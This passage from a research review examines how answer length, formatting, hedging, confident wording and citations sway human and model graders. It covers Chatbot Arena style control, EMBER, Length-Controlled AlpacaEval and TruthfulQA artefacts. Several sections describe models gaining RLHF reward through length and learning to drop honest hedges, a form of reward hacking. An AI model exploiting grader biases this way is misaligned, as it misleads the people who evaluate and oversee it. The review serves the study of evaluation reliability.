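Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, γ is the weight of length, and x is the normalised difference in length. To calculate x, LMSYS divides the difference in tokens by the total, (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), then rescales the result so that the weights of different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 tokens count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

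LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length. Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 300, which gives a ratio of 0.33, and rescaling turns this into x = 1. If the models are equally strong, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. Now suppose A's answers are always longer by this proportion and A wins 55% of the votes. Without style in the formula, A appears stronger by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With length included, A's advantage is 0.20 − 0.249, or about −0.05, so A ranks below B and would win only about 49% of votes if the answers were equally long.

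With length and formatting in the formula, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the real rankings and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length mattered most, since the weights for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that the apparent effect of lists was partly due to length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval makes a similar adjustment to a model judge's choices.

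This method avoids errors introduced by rewriting answers, but LMSYS acknowledges that it is observational. Long answers may win because they explain their reasoning, in which case γ includes some real quality and the adjustment unfairly penalises models that explain more. The method can show that length is associated with winning, but not that length makes evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers, because the votes have no gold labels and the formula gives length the same weight in right and wrong answers. To test that, researchers would need to label each answer as right or wrong and estimate a separate length weight for each group.

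The site, now called Arena, later added emojis and emotional tone to the style features. The weights depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it went back to the unadjusted formula as the default for its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026 it began correcting votes from a new kind of comparison for two further biases, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

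### When right and wrong answers already look different

A test of evaluators can also mislead if its right and wrong answers differ in style to begin with. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each question with one true answer and one false one. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers:

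- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- how varied the vocabulary is

Without seeing the questions, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers to questions held back from its training, compared with 50% for guessing. The negation count was the most useful feature, and removing it lowered accuracy to 62.5%. This is partly to be expected, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often "No". But it also means that an evaluator that merely favours negative answers would seem good at recognising truth.

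Namjoo and colleagues applied the same method to 13 other benchmarks. They measured the problem by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and 0.973 for the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise invented answers. In that part, the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Two of the benchmarks had AUCs close to 0.5.

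To repair TruthfulQA, researchers repeatedly removed the pair that most strengthened the overall pattern and retrained the classifier, until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. They then put back any pairs that did not push it above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. Because they did not rewrite any answers, they did not have to check them again for correctness.

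They also wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of true answers, and used them to test nine classifiers built on the internal representations of language models. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 (3B) chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time when trained on the full TruthfulQA, and 45.0% of the time when trained on the 476 remaining pairs. Training on the smaller set significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the new pairs and didn't significantly change any of them on naturally written questions. The classifiers had clearly learned to use style, whether or not they had also learned to detect truth. However, they were small models trained on the benchmark, so their results don't show how much a current model judge would rely on the same features.

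### Questions to ask about a study

- Did anyone check correctness after the rewriting, and not only before it?
- Did the researchers report results for wrong answers separately, and for right answers too?
- Did the evaluator have a reference answer? With one, it can compare the two texts, so a small effect of style tells little about grading without that help.
- Did the researchers compare the stylistic change with a neutral rewrite of similar size?
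- Could someone guess which answers were right from their style alone?
- Did the researchers ask evaluators whether the answer was correct, or only which answer they preferred?

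## Do graders trust wrong answers more when they sound certain?

To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. For others, the hidden instruction was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if the model knew the topic well. They also asked for simple language in a third set of answers and complex language in a fourth, and gave no style instruction for a fifth.

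The researchers collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. They also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and used their own labels as the gold labels.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
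| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

*Share of answers marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals, from Hosking and colleagues.*

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked less than a third as many in the assertive answers. If the researchers' rates hold for the full set, the crowdworkers missed at least 91% of the wrong assertive answers and at least 43% of the wrong cautious ones. These are minimums because they assume that every answer the crowdworkers marked was wrong. Some of those answers may have been right, so we can't tell from the rates whether the crowdworkers became worse at telling right from wrong when answers were assertive or were just readier to find fault with cautious text.

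There are also few gold labels. The 300 answers are split among five versions, or about 60 each, so rates of 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 wrong answers.

The graders were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. At the median hourly rate, that paid for less than three minutes' work.

### What else the cautious instruction changed

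The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. A grader with fewer claims to check may find errors more easily, whatever the tone.

Sometimes the model answered a different question. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, one cautious model replied that it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The assertive version gave a recipe that began by boiling the berries with sugar and water.

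Another of the researchers' tests suggests why tone might affect verdicts on facts. They sometimes showed graders an answer that the model had written for a different request. Graders marked these answers as less factual, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have influenced their judgment of the facts, and hesitant wording may create such an impression. Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, though this could also mean that graders see good answers as assertive.

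### Adding one phrase to a fixed answer

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, avoided most of these problems in their benchmark, EMBER, by changing only a phrase. They had GPT-4o edit 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, adding either a phrase of certainty, such as "I am confident", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure". People checked the results. The benchmark tests the effect of how a claim is worded, not the effect of making a bolder false claim, such as claiming to have proved a theorem.

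Five model judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether it was correct.

| Judge | Right: certain | Right: plain | Right: hedged | Wrong: certain | Wrong: plain | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% | 38.4% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 8.9% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
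| GPT-4-turbo | 91.4% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

*Share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted, from Lee and colleagues. Their main table appears to swap right and wrong answers for GPT-4-turbo, so that row follows their separate results for each set of questions.*

No judge accepted more of these answers, right or wrong, when they contained a phrase of certainty, but every judge was stricter when they contained a hedge. Leaving out hedges therefore does more to get a wrong answer accepted than adding phrases of certainty.

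Lee and colleagues also report a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change in either direction when a phrase is added. When hedges were added to correct answers, GPT-4o switched 19.8% of its verdicts, almost all from acceptance to rejection. The rate was 47.4% for Llama-3-8B and 4.2% for Llama-3-70B.

In signal detection terms, hedging shifted GPT-4o strongly towards rejecting answers (its criterion, c, rose from −0.27 to 0.29) and made it worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.8). On Bing's answers, c shifted in the same direction, but d′ hardly changed (2.2 in both cases). The shift towards rejection is therefore the more consistent effect, and whether discriminability falls depends on the judge and the answers.

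About 7% of the hedges were "seems unlikely", which can read as a denial of the answer, and about 10% were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which resembles a refusal. A judge that rejects an answer containing one of these phrases may be responding to the apparent denial or refusal rather than to the doubt. The phrases of certainty offer a rough check on whether editing an answer lowers acceptance in general. They lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers by only 1.5 points, compared with 19 for hedges.

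In a second task, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both responses were plain and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. Its accuracy rose slightly, to 95.1%, when only the wrong one contained a phrase of certainty. The effects were much larger for Llama-3-8B, which scored 77.0%, 46.8% and 84.1% in the same three conditions.

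### What people do with hedged answers

People showed a similar pattern when deciding whether to rely on an AI system. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people to imagine a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the start of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty and about 10% when it hedged. They also relied on plain openings about 90% of the time, so they treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Because they never saw an actual answer, these figures measure only how people read the phrases.

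In an interactive version with 50 rounds, other participants saw complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers and certainty only on right ones, they made the correct choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on such answers 73% of the time. After the answers became reliable again, this group made the correct choice only 86% of the time on average. A group that saw five hedged right answers instead recovered to 98%.

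*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on complete answers with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions, while a comparison group had no AI help. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, regardless of whether the answer was right. The hedge was either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

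People who saw AI answers without hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. With personal hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant. People without AI help were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also looked at right and wrong AI answers separately. In the group with personal hedges, a hedge lowered agreement with right answers from 92.2% to 89.2%, and with wrong ones from 56.4% to 48.0%. That means d′, a measure of how well people distinguished the two, stayed at about 1.3. With impersonal hedges, it fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. Hedges placed at random therefore made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy could still improve because people had been too ready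 to accept answers from a system that was wrong half the time.

### Does a reference answer protect graders?

EMBER's human graders hardly reacted to phrases expressing certainty or doubt. Nine people, in three groups of three, each judged 100 answers in one style. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for certain ones and 87.0% for hedged ones.

A likely explanation is that these graders had the reference answer. They only had to check whether two short answers matched, so hedges gave them no useful information. Hosking's graders had to work out for themselves whether longer answers were true, and judging by tone was easier than checking. Kim's participants, who also had no reference answer, reacted to hedges even though the researchers changed only the opening words, so hedges can affect people without a complete change of tone.

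The experiments also differed in their graders and tasks. Lee and colleagues recruited graders through a university and recommended 40 to 60 seconds per short answer, whereas Hosking and colleagues used crowdworkers to check longer texts for many kinds of error. With 300 verdicts per style, EMBER's human test could miss a change of several percentage points. A direct test would give comparable graders the same plain and hedged answers and show the reference answer to only half of the graders.

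Giving model judges a reference answer doesn't stop them from penalizing hedging. GPT-4o rejected many hedged answers that matched the reference, and hedging hurt correct answers more in that task than in the paired task without a reference. The tasks used different questions, so this doesn't show that references make judges more sensitive to hedging, but it does mean the explanation for people can't simply be applied to models.

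### Newer model judges

Newer judges make fewer mistakes when tone and correctness conflict. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA and had a model rewrite the wrong answer to sound assertive and the right one to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8%, and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

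Yin and colleagues report no results for the unaltered pairs, so the remaining mistakes may be due to tone or to the judges not knowing the answers. Warning the judges about confident wording raised the two lower scores to 96.4% and 96.0%, which suggests that tone played some part. But the hesitant answer was right in every pair, so a judge that responded to the warning by simply favouring hesitant answers would also have improved. The judges may also have known many of the answers, which would leave them little reason to rely on tone.

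Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive answers. To provide a baseline, they counted only cases that a judge got right before they introduced a change to test for bias. They found that current judges still had substantial biases, which varied from judge to judge.

Extra confidence also adds little when the questions are about images. Cai and colleagues gave 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions about images and varied the explanation beside each answer. Plain explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive ones lowered it by 12.5. Across 41 persuasion techniques, they found no correlation between how rhetorical the explanations were and how much they misled the judges.

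### The cost of penalising hedges

A hedge can be evidence that an answer is wrong. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested 2023 models on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that hedged. Someone who can't check an answer is therefore right to trust it less if it hedges. But if a judge penalises hedges even when it has been given the correct answer, a model loses marks for honestly expressing uncertainty.

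Suppose two models answer 100 questions and get the same 80 right. The first never hedges, while the second hedges all 20 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones. If Llama-3-8B judged them at its acceptance rates in EMBER, the first model would score about 87 and the second about 74. About 8 points of that gap come from the judge accepting wrong answers more often when they are unhedged, and the other 5 come from it rejecting right answers more often when they are hedged. At GPT-4o's rates, the scores would be about 78 and 75.

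Hedging can reverse a grader's ranking of two models. Llama-3-70B chose a stronger GPT model's answers over a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after Lee and colleagues added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

Training with a penalty for hedging can teach a model not to hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had a public reward model score the openings of answers. Plain openings averaged 4.03, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data used to train the reward model, hedges were more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the data show no general preference for certainty. The content of the answers was not held fixed, so hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

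The same researchers found that models before RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and models after RLHF did the reverse. More recent models still hedge little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

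## Do length, formatting and fluent prose hide errors?

Evaluators often prefer longer answers, but much of the research on length doesn't show whether they also accept more errors in them.

### How much reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward that models gain during RLHF comes from writing longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains automatically generated preferences between replies in a conversation.

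The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. If a model had gained reward only by writing more, reward would not rise within a bin. They also ran RLHF with a reward that ignored content and depended only on how close an answer came to a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, for example, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5.

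| Preferences | Average length, before → after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

*Win rates are against the model before RLHF, with model judges choosing. From Singhal and colleagues.*

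The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the share rose to 15%. The figure for Stack may be high partly because its answers were already close to a length limit before training.

The length-only reward worked about as well as a reward model, but length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for straying from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. A reward that ignores content may therefore still have produced more informative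 answers.

People mildly preferred longer WebGPT answers, choosing them 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which shows that the original model had learned little besides length.

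Balancing worked better on the Stack data. The reward model still predicted 61.9% of choices, and a language model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. Model judges preferred the new answers 57% of the time. Reward models can therefore learn qualities other than length if the data make them easy enough to find.

### Removing length from a model judge's scores

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that length could easily change the results. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. That rose to 64.3% when they asked the model for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as possible while keeping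 all the necessary information.

To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's choices:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(Δθ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + Δψ · γ)

The logistic function turns the sum in brackets into a probability. Δθ is the difference in general strength between the two models, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight of length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a difference of two counts as 0.96, and larger differences add almost nothing more. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all the instructions gives an estimate of the win rate if both models' answers had been equally long.

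With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. But a developer could exploit the correction by cutting short the answers that a model does badly on, because the formula would then treat the losses as an effect of shortness and remove them. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on large values of φ, which makes the formula attribute poor results to the model first.

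The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour longer answers, as its style control showed, so the closer match suggests that the model judge favoured length more strongly than people did. Like Arena's style control, the correction can't show whether length led evaluators to accept more errors, and it may penalise useful detail.

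### Padding and newer judges

Padding an answer with empty text is a cleaner test of verbosity bias, since a judge has no good reason to reward the padding. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same generic, harmless text to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons. The verbosity bias score was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for several releases of a stronger model, MiniMax.

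The small judge's general unreliability probably explains some of this difference. It chose the better answer only 46.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of theirs. Padding affects newer and larger judges less, but it still affects them. The test used only one padding text, and a judge that ignores generic filler might still reward a paragraph of relevant but false detail.

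### Longer explanations make people more confident

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both people's confidence in a language model's answers and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people each saw a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and some with a short one of 24 to 34 words. Others had no explanation, only a line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

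People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But longer explanations did not help them judge which answers were correct. The AUC of their ratings, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference by about four to one.

The longer explanations therefore made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. But participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even without an explanation, so longer explanations could hardly have made them worse at it. Most lacked expert knowledge, and the researchers told those answering trivia questions not to look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.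 The experiment is good evidence about people who can't check an answer, but it doesn't show how a long explanation affects a grader who can.

The models' explanations left out information about how reliable their answers were. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations reached about 0.6. To simulate a system that says "I am not sure" when its internal probability is low and "I am sure" when it is high, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations that fitted this rule. These ratings distinguished right from wrong better than ratings of ordinary explanations did, and a few accurate words about uncertainty helped people more than a hundred words of explanation.

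### Missed errors in programming answers

Experiments with short quiz answers leave out much of what happens when people use chatbots for work. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% to be wordy. ChatGPT's free version then used GPT-3.5, so the error rate is a poor guide to current models, but how readers dealt with the errors is still informative.

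Twelve programmers compared some of these answers with answers written by people, rating 56 pairs. Every participant ran code from at least one answer, and seven searched for unfamiliar terms and read documentation. The participants still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They often missed errors that were hard to check, for example because checking meant reading long documentation.

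When participants missed an error, the researchers asked them why. Seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Participants gave these accounts afterwards, and people don't always know what influenced them. Six also blamed a lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors.

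Participants preferred the human answers about 65% of the time and rated them as more correct on average (4.41 against 3.21). When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it contained an error 77% of the time, but they didn't necessarily miss those errors. A programmer might notice a minor error and still find the answer more useful. And if most of the ChatGPT answers in the study contained errors, most of the preferred ones would too. The 39% figure is better evidence that participants missed errors.

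Neither figure isolates the effect of presentation, because ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in many ways. In a separate sample of 2,000 pairs, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's language was more formal and confident, and that it warned less about the risks of a solution, which is a difference in content as well as tone.

### When length is a useful cue

A longer answer deserves more trust if the extra text contains reasons that the reader can check. In one question from the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a moving cart hits a lighter, stationary cart and sticks to it. The task was to choose which of velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. The right answer is velocity. One short explanation was that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false, since the carts share a velocity only because they are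 stuck together. A longer explanation added that the carts have different masses, so their kinetic energies and momenta can't be equal. A reader who knows some physics can confirm this and rule out the other options, but other readers can't check either explanation.

Length can also be a useful cue if a model writes more on subjects where it makes fewer errors. Kabir and colleagues judged 84% of ChatGPT's answers to the most popular questions to be wordy, compared with 72% for the least popular, but the answers to popular questions contained errors less often. They suggest that the training data included more about these topics. A reader comparing answers across topics could therefore have learned something about accuracy from length, even though most of the extra words were unnecessary.

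Each additional claim in an answer can be wrong. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is then free of errors about 90% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims about 67% of the time. A grader who has time to check five claims chosen at random, and always recognises an error on checking it, will catch any error in the shorter answer. If the longer answer contains one error, the grader has only a one-in-four chance of checking the incorrect claim.

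One programming question concerned a file-upload area on a web page that wasn't working. The human answer was to add a suitable identifier to the upload field in the page's code. ChatGPT misunderstood the question and suggested several irrelevant remedies, such as changing the file's path, finding the file on the computer, and dealing with a browser security rule. A reader who didn't know the cause would have had to try each one. When asked how three settings that control access to parts of a Java program differ, ChatGPT defined related concepts at length but never explained the difference. The definitions made the answer look thorough and the missing explanation harder to notice.

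How a study labels answers determines whether an extra false claim makes an answer wrong. Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct only if it contained no errors, so longer answers had more chances to fail. In a multiple-choice test, a false remark in the explanation doesn't change the label, because only the final choice counts.

### Fluent prose without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained to imitate the answers of stronger commercial models. Imitation improved their style and made them better at following instructions, but it did much less for their factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowdworkers had difficulty detecting the remaining gap between these models and the ones they imitated. A model can therefore learn to write like a better model without becoming as reliable. The finding is about evaluations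 of whole models, so it does not show how often crowdworkers accepted individual wrong answers as correct.

A conversational tone can make even implausible falsehoods more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question. The chatbot gave them false information, including that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who received more conversational replies found the information more credible. Because the chatbot was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone would have increased belief in true information just as much.

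Conversational tone and fluency are also separate features. A chatty reply can seem friendly and tailored to the user, but a formal one can be just as well written. In Kabir and colleagues' study, six programmers said that language style affected their preferences. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured answers, and two liked the casual style of the human ones.

Fluent prose may be especially good at hiding changes in meaning. Over three rounds of assessment by Oliveira and colleagues, the problems shifted from plain factual mistakes and unstable reasoning to distortions of meaning in coherent, well-written answers. A reader can look up a wrong date, but must understand the original to notice that a smooth summary has changed the sense of an idea. The study describes the problems evaluators encountered but does not measure how much fluency misled them.

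### Lists, headings and bold type

Formatting seems to affect preferences less than length does. In Chatbot Arena's style control, the weights for lists, headings and bold text were about a tenth of the weight for length. Five of the twelve programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study said format, such as highlighting and colour, affected which answers they preferred. Dubois and colleagues mention lists as another cue that model judges may rely on, but corrected only for length.

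These findings concern preferences. RM-Bench's Hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, come closer to measuring mistakes about correctness. There are three kinds of Hard pair, and in two of them the wrong answer is also longer. Only the third kind, which compares detailed plain text with detailed formatted text, isolates formatting, and the overall Hard score averages all three.

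Formatting could also make errors easier or harder to detect. A numbered list separates the claims in an answer, which may help a grader check them one at a time. But a list can leave out words that connect the claims, such as "because" and "therefore", and without them a grader may not notice that the claims don't support the conclusion.

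## Do citations and statistics add credibility when they are invented?

An answer can offer false support by citing a source that doesn't exist, citing a real source that doesn't back the claim, inventing a quotation, or inventing a number. Each needs a different check, and some checks take far more work than others.

| False support | Check that would expose it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | Search for the title, then compare the authors, year and place of publication | A minute or two, without expertise |
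| A real source that does not support the claim | Find and read the relevant part of the source | Minutes to hours, often with expertise |
| An invented quotation | Search the source for the exact words | Seconds, if the full text is searchable |
| An invented number | Look for it in the cited source or, if there is none, in the original data | Seconds to hours, and a failed search doesn't prove the number false |

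Quick checks can fail when a reference is partly real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines references in computing education papers, describes one with a real title and the correct conference but entirely wrong authors. A search for the title alone would not expose the error. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a conference paper that cites a nonexistent 2022 journal article on AI for language learning. The citation's link opens a real paper on another subject, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would find nothing wrong.

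A small edit can also make a false claim slower to check. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. Searching for the exact words is then no longer enough, and the reader has to work out what the cited case decided.

### Trust in answers with irrelevant citations

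In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations were the top web search results for the answer for some participants and random links from earlier participants' questions for others.

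Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points over no citations, while random ones raised it by only about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their evidence for this is weak. They directly compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations people checked, and they found no increase in trust. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

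In this experiment, participants checked a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed the link's address. They didn't have to open the page, and they checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). They trusted the answers they checked less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Answers with random citations that people checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, which is not significantly different from 7.73 for answers with no citations. Finding a random link did not noticeably lower trust in the chatbot's later answers.

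Random and relevant citations looked the same until someone checked them. People rarely did, so those who noticed the irrelevant links can explain only a small part of the 0.27-point gap. Some of the gap may be a chance difference between the groups.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI-generated answers to the same nine questions, mostly about public policy, and varied the presentation without changing the text. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is not significant. But the other links in those answers still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a list in which every source was invented.

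The effect on trust may also be short-lived if people get feedback. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of displaying sources and confidence with 5,151 people. The displays had small effects on first impressions, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Graders usually have to judge answers before they get this feedback.

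### When the sources are real

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that measured the effect of sources separately for right and wrong answers. The 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate even when the AI's answer was not.

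| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

*Agreement rates from Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models; d′ calculated from them.*

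The negative values of d′ arose because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly, so people's own guesses tended to favour the wrong answer. Sources raised d′ in both comparisons, although people opened one in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that included sources.

Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong. When the AI's answers came without explanations, adding sources raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. An invented source can add credibility too, but it has none of the evidence that a real source can contain to expose an error. Readers find this out only if they look for the evidence.

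### Votes for answers with more citations

People also tend to prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two models with web search. They adjusted for the number of citations much as LMSYS had done for length, and estimated its weight at 0.209. When two models are equally strong, an answer that leads by one unit on the normalised citation scale has about a 55% chance of winning.

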